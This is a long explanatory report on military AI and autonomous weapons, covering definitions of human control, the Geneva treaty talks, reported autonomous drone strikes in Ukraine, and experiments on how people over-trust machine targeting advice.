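# National priorities for responsible military AI: investment, governance and the balance between autonomy and human control

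## What is military AI, and what does human control over it mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception, prediction or judgement. People use the term "AI" loosely. When American officials call a system AI-enabled, they almost always mean that it uses machine learning, in which developers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules. Russian manufacturers apply the term to many kinds of automated equipment, as Gregory Allen noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute.

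Governments are spending heavily on military AI while promising that people will stay responsible for the use of force. The value of that promise depends on what the software does and what "human control" means. States have debated the phrase in Geneva for more than ten years. In November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

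### Support, decision support and autonomous weapons

Much military AI does not operate weapons. It forecasts demand for spare parts, sorts intelligence, or steers a vehicle when jamming cuts off its satellite signal. Outlook India (2026) reported that Ukraine's defence ministry announced a tool of this kind in October 2026 to predict enemy drone attacks. Errors in support software can still lead to deaths, though its output usually passes through several people before any use of force.

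An AI decision support system is closer to the use of force. It analyses data or recommends targets or actions, and a person formally decides. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives an example of the simplest kind, which marks notable objects in an operator's field of view and can take no further action. Israel says its own, more elaborate tools cross-reference information for intelligence analysts, and that the analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and commanders decide whether to strike. A system still counts as decision support if the person approving its recommendations has no time or information to question them, even though that person's decision is only a formality.

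An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. The system compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The user therefore does not choose the specific object to strike, and probably does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

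Autonomous weapons don't need AI. Mines fit the definition, and so do the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy, a drone several decades old, can circle for up to nine hours until it detects an enemy radar, and then attack it. A remotely operated drone, by contrast, may leave every choice of target to its operator, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Mines are the exception, with grave consequences for civilians.

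The United States and ICRC definitions of autonomous weapons both centre on the ability to "select and engage" targets without further intervention, and in September 2026 the Geneva expert group adopted a working characterisation close to both. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the disagreement when it presents the field as one in which nobody can agree on what the term means. The real disagreement is over borderline cases. A missile that locks on to a vehicle its operator has already chosen falls outside the ICRC's definition, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. For groups of targets, the chair of the Geneva talks put an understanding on record, which the United Nations has transcribed. Under it, people who single out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves, but people who enter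 only a category and leave the system to find members of it are using an autonomous weapon.

### Where software enters an attack

Officers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, identify, decide, strike, assess. Finding a target once meant watching hours of video, but software can now scan the feeds and flag whatever moves. Image-recognition programs can identify objects, for example by telling a tank from a tractor, either for an analyst or, in an autonomous weapon, without one. The decision is different because someone has to weigh whether the object is a lawful target, who else might be hurt, and whether the attack is worth making. Software can estimate blast damage, rank the options, and even choose the particular object to strike. The ICRC maintains that software never takes over the decision to attack, because a human always launches the weapon. Machines have long steered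 weapons during the strike, and they can compare images afterwards to assess the damage.

With Ukraine's newest interceptor drones, an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order, and the interceptor then carries out the pursuit and attack, according to the defence ministry. A Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians, may also have selected its exact target. The New York Times reported that operators directed it to the station and that onboard software then picked the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and specialists inferred this from an Nvidia computer and recognition software found in the wreckage, but Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

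### In, on and out of the loop

Three informal labels describe how much control a person has over a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must start each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person cannot intervene once the weapon is active.

Lawyers and diplomats have never agreed on "in the loop" and "out of the loop" as legal categories, and the labels mislead even professionals. In 2021 an American colonel who worked on counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required him to keep a human in the decision cycle. Allen replied that no such rule existed and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the policy. The labels also leave out how much the person knows. Someone who spends a day studying a lone radar on an empty coast before launching a Harpy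 at it is out of the loop, but may well understand what is about to happen better than someone in the loop who approves a strike in three seconds from a blurred image.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to all these systems. Its rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise defenceless. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires planners and commanders to take all feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

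Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also obliges its parties to review any new weapon before use to check whether the law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. Not every military power has joined the treaty. Türkiye, which has not, told the Geneva group that it would review weapons only in line with its own obligations. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), places the legal duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and rules out any transfer of responsibility to machines.

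The ICRC concludes from these rules that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge, when activating it, the legality of every strike it could carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs. This is because only people can make the legal assessment, and nobody intervenes after activation. The ICRC thinks such a judgement is possible only under strict limits, and only against targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same in the meantime. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a lorry is one only in certain circumstances. A soldier can cease to be a lawful target within seconds, and a sensor may not distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one raising it.

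The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that existing law already forbids weapons this opaque because using one amounts to firing blind. Not all governments that accept the duty to anticipate a weapon's effects interpret it so strictly. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September debate, records Singapore's delegate saying that the law considers a weapon's expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

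### Three formulas for control

Supporters of a treaty favour "meaningful human control", which means that people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct and limit the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2018), which campaigns for such a treaty, applied the phrase to a weapon's "critical functions", the selection and engagement of targets, and treated requiring such control as equivalent to banning weapons that lack it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility can be meaningful only where control is meaningful. Some advocates add that people must exercise this control while they use the weapon. On this view, which appears in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, earlier human input cannot replace control during use, and forces may have to run their systems at human speed.

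The term "meaningful human control" does not specify how many seconds of human review are enough, or how much an operator must understand about a program that its own developers cannot fully explain. Its supporters do not insist on the wording. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch put the substance above the term and called for a prohibition on systems that inherently lack human control.

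Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Surf Wiki). The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and nobody has to approve each attack; judgement at the planning stage and at launch may be enough. This makes the standard usable for a ship's missile defences, where requiring approval for every shot could result in the ship being sunk. But an outsider cannot tell from the wording alone how much judgement is enough. In March 2026 American diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argued that existing law does not require a fixed standard of control, and that one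 could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was the Geneva group's attempt at a bridge. The December 2025 draft gave the phrase content by listing what states should do:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
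- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

This is much more concrete than either alternative, but it left much dependent on "context". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists the questions that delegates still had to answer, including which circumstances determine the amount and timing of control, and whether a person can exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target.

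In September 2026 the wording changed to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase suggested continuous supervision. Singapore objected to that reading on practical grounds, since incoming threats can leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that "indirect" control would become merely remote or procedural. The ICRC held that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of each attack.

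Even states that accept this differ over the list of measures. The ICRC regards them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case, while Canada regards them as options that depend on the context. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that Russia would leave the forms of control to each state. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the agreed text after pressure from states including Russia and the United States. Their removal matters because these properties let a user anticipate a weapon's effects.

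### One drone, three settings

A drone might carry an explosive charge, a camera and software that recognises armoured vehicles. Its operator could use it in three ways. She could watch the video, pick out one tank and order the attack, after which the drone would home in by itself. She could let the software pick the tank and have ten seconds to cancel the attack. Or she could mark four square kilometres on a map, set a forty-minute time limit, enter "tank" as the target type and launch. The drone would then attack the first match, and she would find out about the attack only afterwards.

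People can control such a weapon through its design, limits on its use, and supervision during the flight. The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute likewise said in a joint report of June 2020 that militaries need a combination of controls, according to a summary in Grounded Curiosity.

| Kind of control | She chooses the target | She can veto | She sets area, time and target type |
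|---|---|---|---|
| Loop label | In | On | Out |
| Design | Must keep the drone on the tank she chose | Must recognise tanks correctly and show her a clear picture | Must recognise tanks correctly with nobody checking, and shut down on time |
| Limits of use | A second safeguard | Reduce the number of mistakes she has to catch | Carry most of the weight |
| Supervision | Full, until the drone locks on | Ten seconds, if the radio link holds | None after launch |

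Suppose a bus full of refugees stops beside the tank a minute after launch. The tank is still a military objective, but the expected harm to civilians may have become excessive. If the operator chooses the target herself, she can see the bus and hold fire. If she has a veto, she has ten seconds to notice it. In the last setting no one looks, and the attack can be lawful only if she had good grounds at launch to expect no civilians in the box for the whole forty minutes. She might have such grounds on a sealed stretch of front, but rarely on an open road. If she had entered "person" instead of "tank", the ICRC would see a serious risk of breaking the law in almost any realistic battle.

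The American standard could allow all three settings. Advocates of meaningful human control would want to know what she can actually see and do in her ten seconds, and those who insist on control during use would reject the third setting. Under the measures in the December 2025 draft, the third setting might be allowed against tanks if the box were small and empty enough.

The same drone could offer all three settings in a menu. The Geneva chair recorded that the agreed characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, so this drone would seem to count as autonomous even when its operator picks every target. Investigators who recover the wreckage may learn from the software what the drone could do, but not which setting the operator had chosen.

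## Why do armed forces want more autonomy, and what are the objections?

Most AI-guided drones at the Ukrainian front work in the first of those three settings, in which a person picks the target and the drone finishes the flight. Armed forces want more autonomy than this because jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, some attacks come too fast for people to answer, and there are never enough pilots. Autonomy may also keep soldiers out of danger and make strikes more precise, and a state that limits autonomy may face a rival that doesn't. The war in Ukraine has tested most of these arguments in some way, though much of the evidence comes from officials and manufacturers with an interest in the result.

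### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video, but the radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and comes close to enemy jammers. Pilots also miss because they are tired, frightened or badly trained (Breaking Defense, 2025). Terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, lets software take over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software finds it in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. According to McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025 after its link had failed.

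The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS finding that autonomy raised drone hit rates from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, which is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, claims a smaller gain of two to five times as many hits with its own module, which costs $150 or more.

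A $150 module would be worth buying even if it only doubled a drone's hit rate. A $1,000 drone that hits 15 per cent of the time costs about $6,700 per hit, and the module would cut that to about $3,800.

Terminal guidance was nonetheless rare until recently. Of the nearly 2 million drones Kyiv ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

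The objection to drones that operate without a communications link is that nobody can call them back. With terminal guidance the danger is brief, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A drone that searches for its own target may be out of contact for an hour or more. A Ukrainian specialist in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that on an independent flight of 200 kilometres, a system error could turn the weapon against friendly forces or civilians.

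Software that keeps learning after deployment would be even harder to predict. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that testing gives less assurance about adaptive programs than fixed ones, because an adaptive program's behavior may change when it meets new conditions, and an enemy can deliberately create misleading conditions. According to the article, the weapons reported from Ukraine so far do not adapt this way.

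Defenders of autonomy reply that without it, a jammed drone would often crash at random. This is a good argument for autonomy over the last few hundred metres of flight, but a weaker one for letting the drone choose its target, because armies have other ways to get round jamming. Russia has fielded drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and others that relay signals to one another. Both methods can keep a person in control, though they may reduce range or add complexity. How far jamming makes autonomy necessary changes as new jammers and radios are introduced.

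### What Ukraine allows and what it supports

Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that it consistently keeps a human in the loop and that a person makes the final decision to strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу*. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The same article notes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. No public document therefore defines the terms of the ministry's rules or their exceptions.

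The state is meanwhile pushing autonomy forward as fast as it can. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision and AI. Цензор.НЕТ's *Від навігації до ураження цілей* describes how it helps industry towards that goal:

- Brave1 Market, a state marketplace, offers units 46 AI products, including modules for recognising targets and homing in on them.
- More than 100 companies can train their models on real combat data in a secure facility called Brave1 Dataroom, which concentrates on intercepting aerial targets.
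- Avengers Labs, another platform, gives developers 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, which show infantry as well as tanks, artillery and drones.
- A new AI centre, A1, opened in March to bring the technology into the army and the ministry.

More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make drones that use AI, and units have over 70 types of AI-based strike system. Little of this conflicts with the policy as long as a pilot marks each target.

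The Hornet is harder to reconcile with the ministry's policy. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them on to Russian military targets as they find them. If that description is complete, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. It fits the policy only if an operator still confirms each target remotely, or if the ministry counts the launch as the human decision. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Russian-held Crimea that select targets without a pilot. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported that Ukrainian soldiers still say people make the decision to attack.

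### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier without a human choosing the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře* reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what the developers called Terminator mode, in which they searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. By his account, pilots later sent ordinary drones to inspect the area and found a couple of dead soldiers and a damaged truck.

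Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence, and he makes drones for a living. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Even if he is truthful, the inspection showed bodies and a truck on a heavily shelled front, and somebody then inferred that the drones had hit them. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. It adds that nobody knows how the ten drones compared with piloted ones.

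McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, doubts that the drones selected targets independently, since reports describe them as pre-programmed. But whether pre-programmed drones select their own targets depends on what the developers programmed. The drones would be something like small cruise missiles if they were given the coordinates of known positions, but autonomous weapons if they were given an area and told to attack whatever they found there. Kokhanovskyy's description fits the autonomous case, and the weapon he describes could not have spared a soldier with his hands up.

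### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. The deaths and the location are not in doubt, but the claim that software chose the target is less certain than some headlines suggested. It rests on physical evidence that Ukrainian investigators described to *The New York Times*, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out point by point.

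| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for an operator and sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them | A drone on a fixed, pre-programmed route would look the same |
| Similar drones held a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | They could process images on board | The computer might have served only for navigation |
| The computer's memory held pictures of the terrain | They found their way by comparing the ground with stored images | Whether they also chose targets |
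| The code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack | Its makers built it to pick targets by category | What it picked on this flight |

The code is the strongest evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that missing antennas alone would prove little. Reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the hardware was its own. The published account does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so outsiders must rely on Ukrainian officials' word that the code is linked to that drone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this is the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

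The accounts also differ on what the operators chose. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says they chose the petrol station and left the software to choose only which object to hit there. Under the second account, one could argue that people chose the target and the software chose only the point of impact, and McAuliffe accordingly speaks of partial autonomy. In either case, people sent an explosive drone towards a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a perfect video link might have hit the station and killed more people. As far as anyone can tell, these three died because the drone flew poorly and failed to get round a building.

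### Speed in air defence, and escalation

The oldest and least disputed argument for autonomy in weapons is speed. If a missile flying at 250 metres a second comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 80 seconds to detect it, identify it, decide and fire. If several missiles arrive at once, the crew has much less time for each. Software can do every step in a fraction of the time.

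Propeller-driven attack drones are slower, but they are hard to stop because there are so many of them. Ukraine now brings down many with cheap interceptor drones. UNITED24 Media credits these interceptors with nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills and, with AI assistance, success rates as high as 95 per cent. The second figure is a best case, and units may define "success" differently. Ukraine's air force also uses AI in automated gun turrets (Костенко, 2026, *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*).

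The objection to speed is that it could cause accidental escalation. If one state fields swarms that attack without human approval, its opponent will automate its defences to keep up. The two systems may then react to each other before either government can find out whether the first shot was a mistake. Small Wars Journal compares this to a "flash crash", in which trading programs set one another off and prices collapse within minutes.

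The war in Ukraine cannot show whether this would happen, because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting at full scale and a mistaken shot between them would not start a war. The danger is in a crisis between states still at peace. Supporters of automated air defence can fairly reply that shooting down a drone over one's own territory kills nobody and gives the other side little reason to strike back, as long as the target is a drone and not an airliner. That argument does not apply to automatic counter-attacks on the launcher, which would probably kill or injure the people operating it.

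### Many drones, few operators

Remote control requires at least one trained person for each drone in flight. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) suggests that military planners with the same shortage will regard weapons that need fewer soldiers as a breakthrough. Once drones can fly and find targets alone, the number an army can use depends on how many it can build. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that one developer in Ukraine is working on a battery of 64 interceptors in which people act only at the last step. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though nobody outside China has verified the demonstration.

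Launching many drones at once also weakens responsibility, a problem lawyers call the accountability gap. Unlike someone who launches one drone at one tank, a person who launches 200 at an area can explain afterwards only the launch, not the choice of each target. If one of the 200 hits an ambulance, investigators may look at the commander who authorised the attack, the operator who started it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the office that certified it, and each can blame another.

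Governments reply that no gap exists in law, because commanders and states answer for the weapons they use. That is correct in law, but responsibility can be hard to prove. To convict a commander, a court generally has to establish what he knew or ought to have known, and an autonomous drone without a communications link may leave no operator's log or video. Zaporizhzhia is an exception, because the Russians had not encrypted the computer and Ukrainian specialists could read its contents. Encryption would make such evidence unreadable at almost no cost. States could require weapons to record their choices, but a drone that explodes on impact destroys its recorder, so it would have to transmit the record first and lose some of the advantage of radio silence.

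This dispute is partly about facts, such as what records survive, and partly about values. Payment by the state may satisfy people who care mainly about compensation for victims, but it will not satisfy those who think a particular person should have to answer for each death.

### Fewer soldiers at risk, and the dignity argument

When a machine performs a task, a soldier doesn't have to leave cover to do it, and Ukraine has already taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Remote control provides most of this benefit, since pilots can already sit some way behind the front. Autonomy also helps crews stay hidden, because a drone can then operate without the transmissions that can reveal a pilot's location. This matters to the crews, who are themselves targets.

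The moral objection is that a machine should not decide whether a person dies, even if it picks a lawful target, because it matches a shape to a pattern and cannot recognise that the target is a person. The victim therefore dies without anyone having considered him. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman makes the technical part of this argument in the UNN article, where he says that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. Outlook India notes that the ICRC wants a ban on weapons that target people, partly for ethical reasons.

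Sceptics answer that gunners have killed strangers they could not see or consider as individuals for more than a century, and that a soldier killed by a mortar round dies with no more dignity than one selected by a drone. The objectors' best response is that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, still judged that something at that spot was worth killing for, and could have judged otherwise. With a searching drone, nobody makes that judgement about the particular person. No experiment could settle this disagreement, and better software would not answer the objection, which would apply in full to a machine that never made a mistake. The objection also has little bearing on weapons that attack only missiles or empty vehicles.

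### Precision

Supporters expect autonomous weapons to hit military targets more accurately and so harm fewer civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* gives this as one reason responsible governments will use them, and proposes a red line against deliberate attacks on civilians. Such attacks are already illegal, as the article acknowledges, and banning them does not prevent weapons from hitting civilians by mistake.

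"Precision" covers both hitting the object the weapon aims at and aiming at the right object. Terminal guidance seems to improve the first a great deal, but there is much less public data on the second. The ministry reports that the Avengers software finds 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to find one item. These figures are useful to an analyst, but they do not measure how often the software mistakes something else for enemy equipment.

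This second kind of error can matter more than the first. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and ten of them are military. A program that spots 70 per cent of the military vehicles will find seven. If it also misclassifies just 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles, it will flag about ten of those, so most of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. On a stretch of front where only military vehicles drive, the same program would make almost no such mistakes. A program's precision therefore depends on where it is used, and a hit rate measured at the front does not show how precise the program would be on a road with mostly civilian traffic.

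### Rivals, and everyone else

The last argument is that a government may build autonomous weapons, even if it dislikes them, because it expects its enemy to. Fedorov has called autonomous systems the new nuclear weapons and predicted that the countries that have them will be protected. Ukraine has reason to expect such weapons from Russia. Its officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, and McAuliffe dates Russia's V2U, a drone that can select its own targets, to early 2025. Robert Brovdi still commands Ukraine's drone forces, although he told a British newspaper that in his opinion humanity is losing control of such weapons, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*.

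The nuclear comparison fails because far more people can get autonomous weapons. Few states can make a nuclear bomb, which has helped to make deterrence manageable. The computer from the Russian drones retails from $249, and although Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, resellers do. A Ukrainian volunteer organiser put the cost of adding AI targeting to a drone at about $25 in War Room (2025). Neither of the two main export-control arrangements for missiles and dual-use goods covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Mother Jones reported that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could buy or even build autonomous weapons. Drones in general have already spread this far. In Sudan they caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to the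 United Nations, though only some of those drones were even semi-autonomous.

A supporter of autonomy can answer that restraint in Kyiv or Washington would not take a $249 computer off the market. But the software is harder to obtain than the computer. Training it to recognise a camouflaged tank reliably requires a great deal of labelled combat footage, which few organisations have. Governments that produce such data and train models on it can still decide who receives the data and the models. How fast the weapons spread therefore depends partly on choices these governments are making now.

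### The narrow case and the broad one

The case for autonomy is strongest when software shoots down incoming missiles and drones, finishes an attack on a target that a person has picked, or searches for unmistakably military objects where there are no civilians. The arguments about speed and jamming matter most in these uses, and errors are likely to be fewer. The dignity argument largely doesn't apply when the software selects objects rather than people. A government can accept these uses and still keep a firm rule that people choose whom to kill.

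The broad case for autonomy covers weapons that search for people, or for ordinary objects in places where civilians live. Jamming only partly justifies such weapons, because a drone can survive the last 500 metres without choosing its own target. The need for speed hardly justifies them, since a man in a trench moves far more slowly than a threat approaching at 250 metres a second. The remaining reasons are mass, safety for one's own soldiers and fear of the enemy. These are serious reasons for a country that is short of soldiers and fighting for its existence, but every objection to autonomy applies fully to these weapons. The Russian drone that had learned to recognise propane tanks is one example, and the test near Chasiv Yar is another, if it happened as described.

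The Hornet falls in between. It hunts supply vehicles far from the trenches, on the roads that link Russia with Crimea, where an army lorry may be driving behind a civilian one of the same make.

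## Can a human supervisor really control a fast system?

Most national policies, including Ukraine's rule that a person makes the final decision to strike, are based on the assumption that someone who approves or watches a machine's work also controls it. That person has control only if they notice the machine's mistakes in time to overrule it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful".

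### How supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

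More reliable machines can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made more of these errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because an operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely.

Supervisors also tend to lose situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is where and what is about to happen. An operator who identifies aircraft herself builds that picture as she works, but one who only monitors the software may have to build it from nothing when a track looks odd. In air defence, she may have less than a minute to do so.

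During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. Both batteries had crews, so a rule requiring human supervision would probably have changed little.

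Distrusting a system can also be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look in each. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could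 then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the differences are modest, and very few people were at the expert end, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study is also better evidence about reliance than about bias, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct.

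In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right; for rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one in training, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

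Military education may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their comparison can't establish this because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were already far better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for civilians, which is barely better than guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every other difference between the groups. The civilians also took the test three years earlier than the cadets.

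The study may also overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. Both groups appear to have done so in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which would be a great deal of algorithm aversion. But the count for civilians covers 1,592 rounds, about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

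Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much worse results with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and the participants then decided whether to fire a missile.

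When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than chance. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. A plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid with facial expressions.

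Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and they stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. They also counted only disagreements, which makes their percentages higher than the West Point ones. But part of the difference is probably that the cadets could check each aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An operator who sees a target only through the software that recommends it is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

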